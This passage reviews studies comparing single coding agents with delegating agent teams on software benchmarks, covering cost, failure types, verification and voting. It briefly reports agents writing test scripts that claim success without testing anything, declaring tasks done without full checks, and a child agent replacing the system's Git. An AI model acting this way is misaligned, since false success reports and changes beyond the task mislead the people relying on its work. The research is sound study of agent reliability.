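At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the delegating version or better. After spending $3 on a ProgramBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone had a program that passed 67.6% of the tests on average, while the delegating version had no working program. The delegating version caught up only after spending about four times what the single agent usually spent in total. When the child agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs roughly a twentieth as much as Sol, the delegating version scored below the single agent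 on both benchmarks and still cost more.

Delegation saved time on NL2Repo, where runs took 19 minutes instead of 27. After five minutes, the delegating version passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent passed 16.9%. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that child agents write in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the root agent has written the file that connects the modules.

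Two runs of the same kind on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than the average gain from delegation. On 10 of the 30 tasks, delegation helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. On ripsecrets, for example, it raised the score by 2.6 points the first time and lowered it by 15.7 the second. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces this variation, but the margin of error is still about 3 points either way if the differences between reruns roughly follow a normal distribution. Gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points could therefore easily be chance, though all four comparisons point in the same direction.

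### Checking against the original program

On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's child agents hardly did any programming. In one set of 30 runs, the root agents started 331 children, and only two of them wrote any code for the program itself. The others ran the original program on various inputs and reported how it behaved.

A single agent could do this too, but it tended to stop too early. Lyu and colleagues read the ends of 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks, and every run stopped right after one of the agent's own checks passed. On skeema, a database tool, those checks never connected to a working database. On gittype, a program for practising typing, the agent compared ordinary output and error messages as one stream, so it missed that its program sent some messages to the wrong stream. Each run failed 56 to 75 tests because of this mistake.

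The researchers tested whether missing checks explained the gain by adding a different sentence to the single agent's prompt. They told the agent to try all the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing code, record the results, and check each one before finishing. The table shows the effect on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from delegating | Gain from the sentence | Extra cost of delegating | Extra cost of the sentence |
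|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered 6.7 of the 8.8 points. On atlas, a tool for database schemas, a single agent passed 47% of the tests for $2.20, a single agent with the sentence passed 75% for $3.80, and a delegating agent passed 77% for $31. But the average depends heavily on a few tasks like atlas. The median gain was 1.3 points from the sentence and 4.9 from delegating.

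The reminder to run more checks did little for the later models. GPT-6.1 Sol may not need it, since it worked on these tasks for 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On four of the hard tasks, its child agents also wrote 42 to 72% of the finished code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's wrote none, and the reminder can't make up for that difference.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that delegation helps less as single agents improve, because the average gain from it fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Their results on individual tasks only partly support this. On six of the 16 tasks, the average gain fell from 15.0 points to 2.9. GPT-6.1 Sol working alone passed at least 80% of the tests on five of those six, which left little room for improvement. On the other ten tasks, the median gain rose from about 2 points to 8.4. The average gain on those ten still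 fell, because delegation lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 28.4 points on quinn, a networking library, where one child agent's module made every client call wait 30 seconds.

On each of nine tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol passed fewer than 80% of the tests when working alone, and delegation raised its score by 8 to 10 percentage points on six of them. These results come mostly from single runs, but six gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. Delegation probably still helps with programs that the model is far from finishing alone.

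More checking helps only if the agent has something reliable to check against. NL2Repo has no working copy, so the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to verify every example in the specification. This lowered its score on all four tasks they tried. Even the original sentence did not help when GPT-5.6 Sol ran in another harness, DeepSeek's dsh. Seeing real tests helped much more. For sqlparse, an NL2Repo library, the researchers ran the single agent and the delegating version for four hours and showed them 93 of the 461 hidden tests. On the other 368 tests, the single agent passed 86.7% and two delegating runs passed 86.1% and 87.0%. Without visible tests, the averages were 71.5% for the single agent and 82.0% with delegation.

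In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) also found that child agents were most useful for exploring the original program. They ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks three times in their own harness. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%, or 57.7% with a longer prompt on how to plan, implement and verify. With child agents, it scored up to 63.6%. A root agent that delegated only the exploration scored as well as one that also delegated programming and testing, and cost half as much.

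Cheap child models were good enough for exploring. With Luna as the child model, the score was 60.5% at $0.50 per task, compared with 63.6% at $1.24 when Sol did everything. When Luna wrote the code, the score fell slightly below the single agent's. Samway and colleagues also tried Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and the tests, where delegating the programming usually worked best. That comparison has only 16 tasks, but the result makes sense because there is little to discover when the layout and tests are already provided.

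### Restarting with an empty context

An agent that keeps working for many hours can still get stuck. To study this, Lyu and colleagues chose three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays the differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses style sheets for web pages; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. Whenever an agent said it was finished, the harness prompted it to continue. Single agents had up to 20 hours, and delegating agents normally had four. The researchers also changed the delegating agents' prompt to urge the root to use up to 20 children and give each its own module.

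After 8 to 12 hours, the single agents made little further progress. The researchers then continued from the existing code in two ways. One agent resumed with its history, which Codex compacted when necessary. The other started with an empty context and restarted every three hours. In all six comparisons (three tasks, each with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), the restarted agent was ahead after the first hour. Its lead was usually about half a point, and in five of the six comparisons the final scores were close.

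The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. When the two continuations began, the program passed 81.8% of the tests, and the resumed agent's context listed one open item, syntax highlighting. In the next hour, that agent made 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original program on highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests concerned it, and passed no additional tests. Two agents with empty contexts read the notes and the manual, compared 37 and 22 features while the resumed agent compared 6, and passed 19 and 48 more tests within the hour. By the time each line of work had cost $153 in total, the restarted agents had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, the resumed agent 82.5%, and a separate delegating run 90.1%.

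The resumed agent struggled more because of a bad priority than because of a long context. It had started focusing on highlighting before its history was compacted, and its notes preserved that goal. A child agent with an empty context and a restarted single agent both avoid this problem. When the researchers restarted from the same code with child agents, scores rose sooner but were no higher at equal cost.

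### One file or many modules

The table gives the final scores of the long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, in percent.

| Task | Single agent | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2 (20 hours, $260) | 91.5 (8.5 hours, $1,201) |
| lightningcss | 77.1 (18.2 hours, $435) | 77.7 (4 hours, $269) |
| solar | 66.4 (8.4 hours, $128) | 46.0 (4 hours, $73) |

On delta, the delegating run was also ahead at equal cost, reaching 84.0% after spending $260. Restarting did not close this gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best single-agent run was still 5.5 points behind at equal cost.

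In its version of delta, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. Yang and colleagues, who built ProgramBench, had already observed this habit in models. The delegating run produced 22 files, the largest of which held 12% of the lines. Over the three tasks, functions had a median length of 24 lines with delegation and 33 with a single agent. Later models organize their code better without child agents. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a median of 21 files alone and 26 with children, though on delta it still kept 89% of its lines in one file.

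Lyu and colleagues suggest that modular code explains the remaining gain on delta, but they only observed this and did not test it. On lightningcss, the single agent also wrote one file, and the scores were almost equal. The delegating run on delta also checked more of the program. Within an hour it had compared 74 of 85 features with the original, while the single agent had compared 31. Dividing a program into modules may help mainly because each child then checks its own part. The instruction to divide the work explains little by itself, since a single agent that received it but had no children gained 3.5 points on delta in four hours, compared with 13.8 for the version with children. The researchers chose delta partly because delegation had helped most there, so the effect on a typical task is probably smaller.

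On solar, the root agent in the delegating run edited code that every input passes through. It added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which every import line in a Solidity program contains. It then tried 27 one-line test programs and saw no problem. This edit and a similar one broke well over 100 previously passing tests.

Those errors explain only part of the result. The single agent passed another 296 tests that the delegating run never passed, and two more delegating runs also finished behind it, at 54% and 57%. The first delegating run had also stopped working after 2.3 hours because the harness failed to prompt it to continue. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the delegating version of solar led by 85.4% to 73.0% after four hours. The single agent needed 20 hours to spend the same amount, and by then it was 6.7 points ahead.

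Splitting a program into modules also creates interfaces that some agent has to manage. On lua, a programming-language interpreter, the root wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a child. Two of the libraries needed the core's record of active function calls, but no agent was responsible for providing access to it. This caused 69 test failures, and the program scored 90.1%, compared with 94.5% for the single agent.

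### The same comparison on Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with one run per condition. On ten random ProgramBench tasks, allowing delegation raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. The gain came from three tasks, delta, solar and lightningcss, whose scores rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. Opus 5.5 mostly delegated where it helped, since on six of the other tasks the root agent started at most two child agents and the scores with and without delegation allowed were within 2 points of each other.

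On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average score fell from 94.4% to 90.5% with delegation. The drop came from one task, whose hidden tests import helper functions that the delegating root agent had left out. The other nine tasks scored the same with and without delegation.

Opus 5.5 also stopped early on atlas, after an hour, with 81.7% of the tests passed. It reached 91.1% when the harness made it continue for four hours and 91.5% when the prompt told it to explore the original program first. But another run with neither change reached 91.7%, so when an agent stops is partly luck. In longer runs, those with delegation scored higher than those without it on delta (81.3% to 78.4%) and solar (91.5% to 81.3%), at about twice the cost. The poor solar result in Codex was therefore not due to the task itself. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, also run in Claude Code, never delegated on either task, although they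 were allowed to.

### Three products with delegation on and off

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code on the 354 tasks, with and without delegation. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780. Delegation multiplied token use by 1.41 in Claude Code, about 2.4 in Kimi Code and 3.31 in Codex.

The study used tasks from five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair an existing project, and in RepoZero they translate Python packages into JavaScript or C code into Rust. The other three are NL2Repo, ProgramBench and *LoopsBench* (2026), which has long projects made of interdependent units. The strongest configuration in the original LoopsBench tests completed only 25% of the tasks. The table shows how delegation changed the average percentage of tests passed, in percentage points.

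| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | 150 | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

Across the last four benchmarks, which are ordered from smallest to largest program size, the mean change rises from −8.29 points on RepoZero to +4.31 on LoopsBench. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger tasks benefit more. The Codex results fit this interpretation well, since they rise steadily with program size. The low mean on RepoZero is weaker support, because nearly all of the decline comes from Claude Code.

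LoopsBench is the only benchmark on which all three products improved. Of its 28 tasks, Claude Code completed 6 with delegation and 2 without, Codex completed 7 with delegation and 6 without, and Kimi Code completed 7 either way. Codex used 4.5 times as many tokens with delegation to complete one more task.

The worst result was on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Code solved 83% of tasks without delegation and 59% with it. Five tasks were solved only with delegation and 29 only without. Kimi Code's score fell from 77% to 59% with delegation. Codex scored 71% both times, but nine tasks were solved only with delegation and nine others only without, which suggests how much single runs vary. Most repairs in this benchmark change a few lines in one place, so there is little work to divide among child agents.

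Even the single agent's 83% is low for Claude Opus 5, which *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists at 96.0% on the same benchmark. Something in the test conditions, perhaps the time limit, may have lowered the single agent's score and lowered the slower delegating version's score even more.

### Where delegation helped

Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs in which the run with delegation passed more tests, completed a task that the single agent did not, or was clearly faster without a loss of quality. They found three ways the child agents had helped.

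Some children did separate parts of the work while the root wrote the core, as in the justext run described earlier. In that run, the root used the results of all eight children before running its final tests.

In other runs, several agents worked on the same task, and the root chose between their results or combined them. On Halite, a ProgramBench task to rebuild a game environment, Codex's root and a child each wrote a version. The root combined the child's map handling with its own message handling, which was better. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests. The single agent's program did not build, so it passed none. On unidecode, which converts text to plain letters, children offered versions based on two different releases of the library, and the root compared them and chose the one based on the newer release.

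Children also corrected the root's mistakes. In a LoopsBench task on computer security, a child worked out a mathematical condition for recovering a secret key from two signatures that reuse a random number. The root was still writing the rest of the project, so the root had time to rewrite its recovery method. The finished work passed every check, unlike the single agent's.

In each case, the root received something useful in time and put it into the program. The pairs show how delegation can help, but not how often, because the researchers picked them for their good outcomes. Some of the single agents may have had a bad run. The one that failed to build Halite might have succeeded on a second attempt, which would have cost less than delegating.

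### Why the two studies differ

The two studies found similar results where they tested the same thing. For Codex on NL2Repo, Li and colleagues found a gain of 2.6 points, and Lyu and colleagues found a gain of 2.9. On ProgramBench, the gains were 4.8 points in the first study and 1.2 to 4.7 in the second, and delegation used about three times as many resources in both. The large losses all occurred with Claude Code and Kimi Code.

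Time limits explain much of this, at least on ProgramBench. Most of the runs in Claude Code and Kimi Code probably hit the 40-minute limit that ended the seqtk run. On average they passed less than 2% of the tests, with or without delegation. With a four-hour limit and no delegation, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 90.7% of the tests on its ten tasks. It is a newer model, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Under a short limit, the root may not finish a program that runs if its children spend too long exploring. The ProgramBench results for these two products are therefore weak evidence about how delegation performs when there is enough time.

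The studies also enabled delegation in different ways. An instruction that permits delegation "when useful" lets the root decline, and Opus 5.5 mostly declined on easier tasks. Li and colleagues switched on a special mode in each product. In Claude Code, this mode has the model write a workflow for its children, which is a lot of setup for a repair of a few lines. Some of the losses on small tasks may therefore come from unnecessary delegation. The models differed too, and Opus 5 may be worse than Opus 5.5 at judging when to delegate, but no experiment has compared the two under the same conditions.

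The studies also disagree about which tasks benefit most from delegation, since the delegating agents tested by Samway and colleagues gained most on easy tasks. Their single agents used a medium reasoning setting and worked for about two minutes per task, compared with 39 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol in the study by Lyu and colleagues. An easy program may still have gaps that child agents could find after two minutes, but a single agent has usually finished it by 39 minutes, so only the hard programs leave room for improvement.

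Li and colleagues ran most tasks only once in each mode. Samway and colleagues found differences of 6 to 11 points between reruns of a task, similar to the 7 points above. If LoopsBench runs also vary by about 7 points, the margin of error is about ±3 points for one product's gain over 28 tasks and about ±2 points for the mean gain over all three products. The average gain of 4.3 points would then be larger than chance alone would explain, but Claude Code's gain of 2.9 points would not.

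## How delegated work fails, and what checking recovers

Average scores do not show what went wrong in a particular run, so Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could delegate. They compared each with the same product's run on the same task without delegation. Two people labelled every run independently and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The team found 804 coordination failures across 650 of the runs.

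### Four kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | Instances | Share (%) | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | 33.2 | One agent overwrites another's part of the finished product (120) |
| Managing running children | 233 | 29.0 | A child has to stop before it finishes (128) |
| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5 | Too many children use up the time or budget (154) |
| Passing on context | 75 | 9.3 | A replacement child starts again without the earlier findings (25) |

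The first three patterns in the last column account for exactly half of all the instances.

Some mistakes in dividing the work are simple. When Kimi Code had to rebuild a Python library called verifiers, its root assigned the parsers, scripts, documentation, example environments and a mock client to five children. No agent got the core module that the rest depended on. One child reported that it could not test the whole program because the core classes were missing, but the finished package still passed none of the tests. In another run, rebuilding a log file highlighter called tailspin, Kimi Code started 17 children to investigate how the original behaved and none to write the program. The root waited for all their reports and was still planning the code when the run ended, so the run passed 0 of 785 tests.

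Failures in managing child agents often come from waiting, as in the seqtk run described earlier. On the hopscotch-map task, Claude Code's root agent had already built a program and checked that it passed all 39 official tests. Close to the deadline, it began a ten-minute wait for a child whose work it no longer needed, and time ran out before it could declare the task finished. In other runs, the root did not react when a child failed. A provider's rate limit interrupted one child that was looking for errors in a translated program, and the root neither restarted the child nor did the search itself.

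When context does not reach the right agent, children produce parts that do not fit together. In Kimi Code's version of a file library called python-fsutil, one child wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while the child writing the tests expected text such as "755". The first joint test run showed nine failures, which the root had to resolve. A brief can also contain too much. One of Claude Code's workflows collected up to 60 findings from each investigating child into an 80,000-character brief. The child that received it repeated the investigation anyway and never wrote the required file.

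In a typical case of agents overwriting each other's work, a Codex child replaced the main file of a translated program that the root had already written and built. The child's version used a different layout, and the root had to reconcile the two. Agents can also interfere with each other outside the project. Two of Claude Code's children used the folder `/tmp/t1` for test data, and one deleted and recreated it while the other was working. The other continued with the wrong data without noticing. Another child replaced the system's copy of Git, which changed the results of later checks. Preventing either accident would require giving each child its own container or virtual machine, because separate copies of the code on one computer still share its temporary folders and installed programs.

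The shares measure how often agents interfered with each other, not how much damage they did. The Codex program passed its official test despite the overwriting, and the translated program whose checker failed passed 147 of 148 tests. The shares also depend on the time limits. Children that had to stop early and batches that used up the budget make up 35% of the instances, and both should be less common when a run has four hours instead of 40 minutes.

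### Different products, different failures

Agents writing to the same files at the same time account for 62.9% of the failures in Codex. This fits its design, since the root agent keeps programming after it starts a child and both usually work in the same folder. In Claude Code, the largest share of failures, 39.8%, comes from spending too much effort on some parallel subtasks and too little on the others. Its workflows can add one stage of children after another. On hard LoopsBench tasks, it started an average of 134 children per run, although on average no more than about 25 were active at once. On tailspin, it sent children to investigate ten areas of behaviour and then added critics, but the program still did not build at the deadline.

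Li and colleagues give no such share for Kimi Code. Most of its published cases involve a large batch that the root planned once and could not correct while it ran. On hard LoopsBench tasks, Kimi Code started half as many children as Claude Code, but its peak number of active children averaged 37.

The most useful precaution would therefore be separate working copies for Codex, a limit on investigation and review for Claude Code, and smaller batches with a deadline for Kimi Code.

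### What changed since MAST

The best-known earlier taxonomy of failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines 14 types of failure and applies them to 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Faults in system design made up 44.2% of the failures, misunderstandings between agents 32.3%, and missing or faulty checks 23.5%. Many of the checking agents made only superficial checks, such as confirming that a program compiled.

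Most of those systems used older models in roles that a developer had fixed, such as programmer and tester, and the agents mostly took turns. If the developer divided the work badly, they could correct the division once for all later runs. In the products that Li and colleagues studied, the root divides the work anew for every task, so it can make a new mistake each time. It also chooses how many children to start and when to wait for them. Overwritten files and badly timed joins hardly arise when agents take turns, but they are among the largest groups in the newer taxonomy.

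According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the MAST failure types do not arise when each agent has its own context: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. The claim about repetition seems too optimistic. In one of Claude Code's runs, the harness restarted a stalled child agent several times with the same brief, and each replacement reread the source code and repeated the same experiments. When the deadline arrived after four such attempts, the run had produced only a configuration file.

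The percentages in the two taxonomies are not comparable, because Li and colleagues counted only failures of coordination. A poor test written by a single agent would count under MAST but not under the newer taxonomy. This affects the apparent fall in checking failures from 23.5% to about 5%. The 5% combines cases where the root declared success without a full check, a checking child never reported, or an agent changed the program after the check.

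### How errors add up

Suppose a task succeeds only if all 20 of its child agents succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance of success. The task then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of success.

Now suppose that a check catches 80% of the failures, never rejects good work, and allows each child one retry, which again succeeds 95% of the time. Each child's chance of success rises to

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

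and the chance for the whole task to 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. Most of the remaining failures are ones that the check missed. Unlimited retries would therefore raise the figure only to 81%, while a check that caught 95% of failures would raise it to 91% with a single retry.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the children tend to fail together, the chance that all 20 succeed is higher than 36%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where all succeed or all fail, it is 95%. But shared errors also make checking less effective. A retry by the same model with the same brief is likely to repeat a misunderstanding, and a reviewer running that model may share it. If retries worked only half the time, the 79% would fall to 54%. If the check also caught only 40% of failures, the figure would fall to 44%.

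*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Copies of a single model should differ even less, since the only differences between them are their briefs and the randomness in how they generate text.

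### Tests and reviewing children

Tests that a model writes for its own program can repeat the model's misunderstandings. A compiler, an existing test suite or a working copy of the original program is useful mainly because the model did not write it, so it is free of those misunderstandings. This also explains why Lyu and colleagues could recover much of the gain from delegation by telling a single agent to explore the original program first.

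Tests that agents write for their own work are weaker evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that had to create programming tasks along with their tests, and often wrote scripts that reported success without testing anything. Even a test that does check the work can miss something. In one Kimi Code run, the root agent compared its program's ordinary output with the original's and then declared the task complete. It hadn't compared the error messages, although it knew it had simplified some of them.

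A reviewing child agent can notice things that no test covers. On a task called trimming, a child's child examined the original project and found the rule for naming the columns of a spreadsheet file. Codex's finished program passed every test, while the run without delegation failed. The review helped because it brought in evidence from outside the agents' own reasoning. A reviewer that uses the same model and only rereads the code has less to add, although starting it with an empty context helps, as Yan found with Devin.

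Reviewers also take time, and they have to report before the run ends. Li and colleagues found 17 instances in which a checking child's result never reached the root. In another seven, an agent merged further changes after the check, so the root delivered a version that had not been checked.

Small, cheap models can do some of the checking. In *Delegent* (2026), a harness for lowering costs, they run the tests as child agents and report only the failures. The root makes all the code changes. It is warned that reports can be wrong and instructed to check a fact before basing a repair on it.

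### Sources in reports

The root can't check most research reports by running a test, so it has to rely on the sources that Lan and colleagues require in each report. An error that the root accepts can enter the next brief as an established fact. Lan and colleagues also have the root decide between conflicting reports, because only the root has seen all of them.

If one of a report's ten claims is false and the root checks the sources for three claims at random, it has a 30% chance of including the false one. Checking the claims that the answer depends on is a better use of the same effort. For these checks, *Delegent* tells the root to run a single targeted search or read only the relevant part of a document.

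Checking each claim in a child agent's report against its cited source finds claims that the source does not support. It cannot find facts that the child read but left out, and it is little help when the source is wrong. If two children cite the same mistaken web page, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Voting, and a task of a million steps

The harness can also give the same subtask to several agents and accept the answer most of them give. This works when the agents tend to agree on the right answer but make different errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 points from voting on school mathematics problems, and notes that the gain disappears if all the agents make the same errors.

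*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by 2025 standards.

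MAKER has no root agent. A conventional program starts a new model call for each move and gives it the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the position that results, which the program passes to the next call. For each move, the program collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

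1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To solve the puzzle, it has to win 1,048,575 times in a row. The table shows the chance of that for two error rates.

| Lead required (k) | 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 1 wrong answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini's short answers were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, and Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of k = 3. A move takes about k / (2p − 1) answers, where p is the probability that an answer is correct, so the whole puzzle needed a little over 3 million answers. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this error rate, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of 4 instead of 3, so each step would take only a third more answers.

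The cost rises much faster if each call has to make many moves, because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. For m moves per call, the formula multiplies the cost by about 1 / pᵐ⁻¹. At one error per 1,000 moves, this adds only 10% for 100 moves per call but multiplies the cost by about 22,000 for 10,000 moves. Moderate-sized subtasks would therefore be affordable with an accurate model, provided its error rate did not rise as its answers got longer.

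The formula assumes independent errors, an assumption Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two runs over 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong both times. Over the full puzzle, however, the first two answers were both wrong more often than expected by chance. MAKER reduces such shared errors by discarding answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate rose to around 10% on answers longer than about 700 tokens.

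One move still needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and so made the same illegal move each time, but it wrote down different resulting positions. The program compared the move and position together, so the votes for these wrong answers were split among different candidates, which probably helped the right answer win.

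### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning for later research. Every prompt included the strategy. Each move has exactly one right answer under that strategy, and a program can compare two answers character by character. Everything a call needs fits into a short prompt. Because the right moves were known, the researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand and use it to choose the model and the lead. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle perfectly, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study reliability.

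*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used three-way votes in a similar task, computing an MD5 hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) through 196 dependent calls. In this task too, the algorithm already specifies every step.

Voting suits small facts with a definite form. For example, three child agents could each look for the first date on which Store 14's sales appear twice, and the harness could compare their dates. Most delegated work is harder to compare, because two good research reports rarely have the same wording and two correct programs can have entirely different code. A harness could use another model to judge whether two reports agree, but that model can also make mistakes.

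More votes also bring less than their number suggests when errors are shared. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth if their errors have a correlation of ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Giving the voters different strategies did not help on the competition mathematics problems in that study. Using different models may not help either. In the test on Colombian law, a vote among all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which model is right.

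Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at using voting to divide a task. Several agents each propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other agents vote on the proposals. The parts can be split again, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% on six-digit ones. This goes beyond executing a known plan, but multiplication has a standard decomposition that appears many times in every model's training data, and no such decomposition exists for an unfamiliar codebase.

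### Failures that checks do not reach

None of these checks helps if the brief itself is wrong, because they compare a child's work with its brief, with a test or with other attempts at the same brief. Suppose the root has a 10% chance of omitting a necessary requirement from all the briefs. Even if checking made each child perfect, the whole task would succeed at most 90% of the time. With the imperfect check from the earlier example, it would succeed about 71% of the time (0.90 × 0.79).

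This happened when Kimi Code rebuilt icecream, a Python debugging library. The specification required the package's details to be available through a particular form of import. The child agent responsible for the package never received that requirement and returned the relevant file unchanged. The finished library passed all the official tests, so they did not reveal the problem either.

A wrong division of the task is just as hard for the child agents to see. In the verifiers run, all five children could have done their parts perfectly and the core module would still have been missing. A reviewer who read the original specification would probably have noticed the omission, which could not be seen from the five briefs alone.

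At least one check should compare the finished product with the user's request, without using the briefs. Cemri and colleagues added a similar check to ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. This final check against the task's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6 points. The root can do this check itself, but it may miss a requirement it left out of the briefs. A new child that receives the user's exact words and no plan is less likely to repeat the omission.

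A check is useful only if there is enough time left to act on the result. In the verifiers run, a child noticed that the core was missing. In the 282 instances where children had to stop early or used up the budget, a better final check would have come too late. The root has to set aside time for checking and repairs before it starts the children, and it should join the parts early enough to run them together at least once.

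In the sales example, A and B could each report accurately, and the root could repair the import correctly. But if the sales report also counted refunds as sales, the totals would still be wrong. Checking A's or B's work would not reveal this error, because neither had a reason to look at refunds. Comparing the new totals with the company's bank deposits might reveal it.
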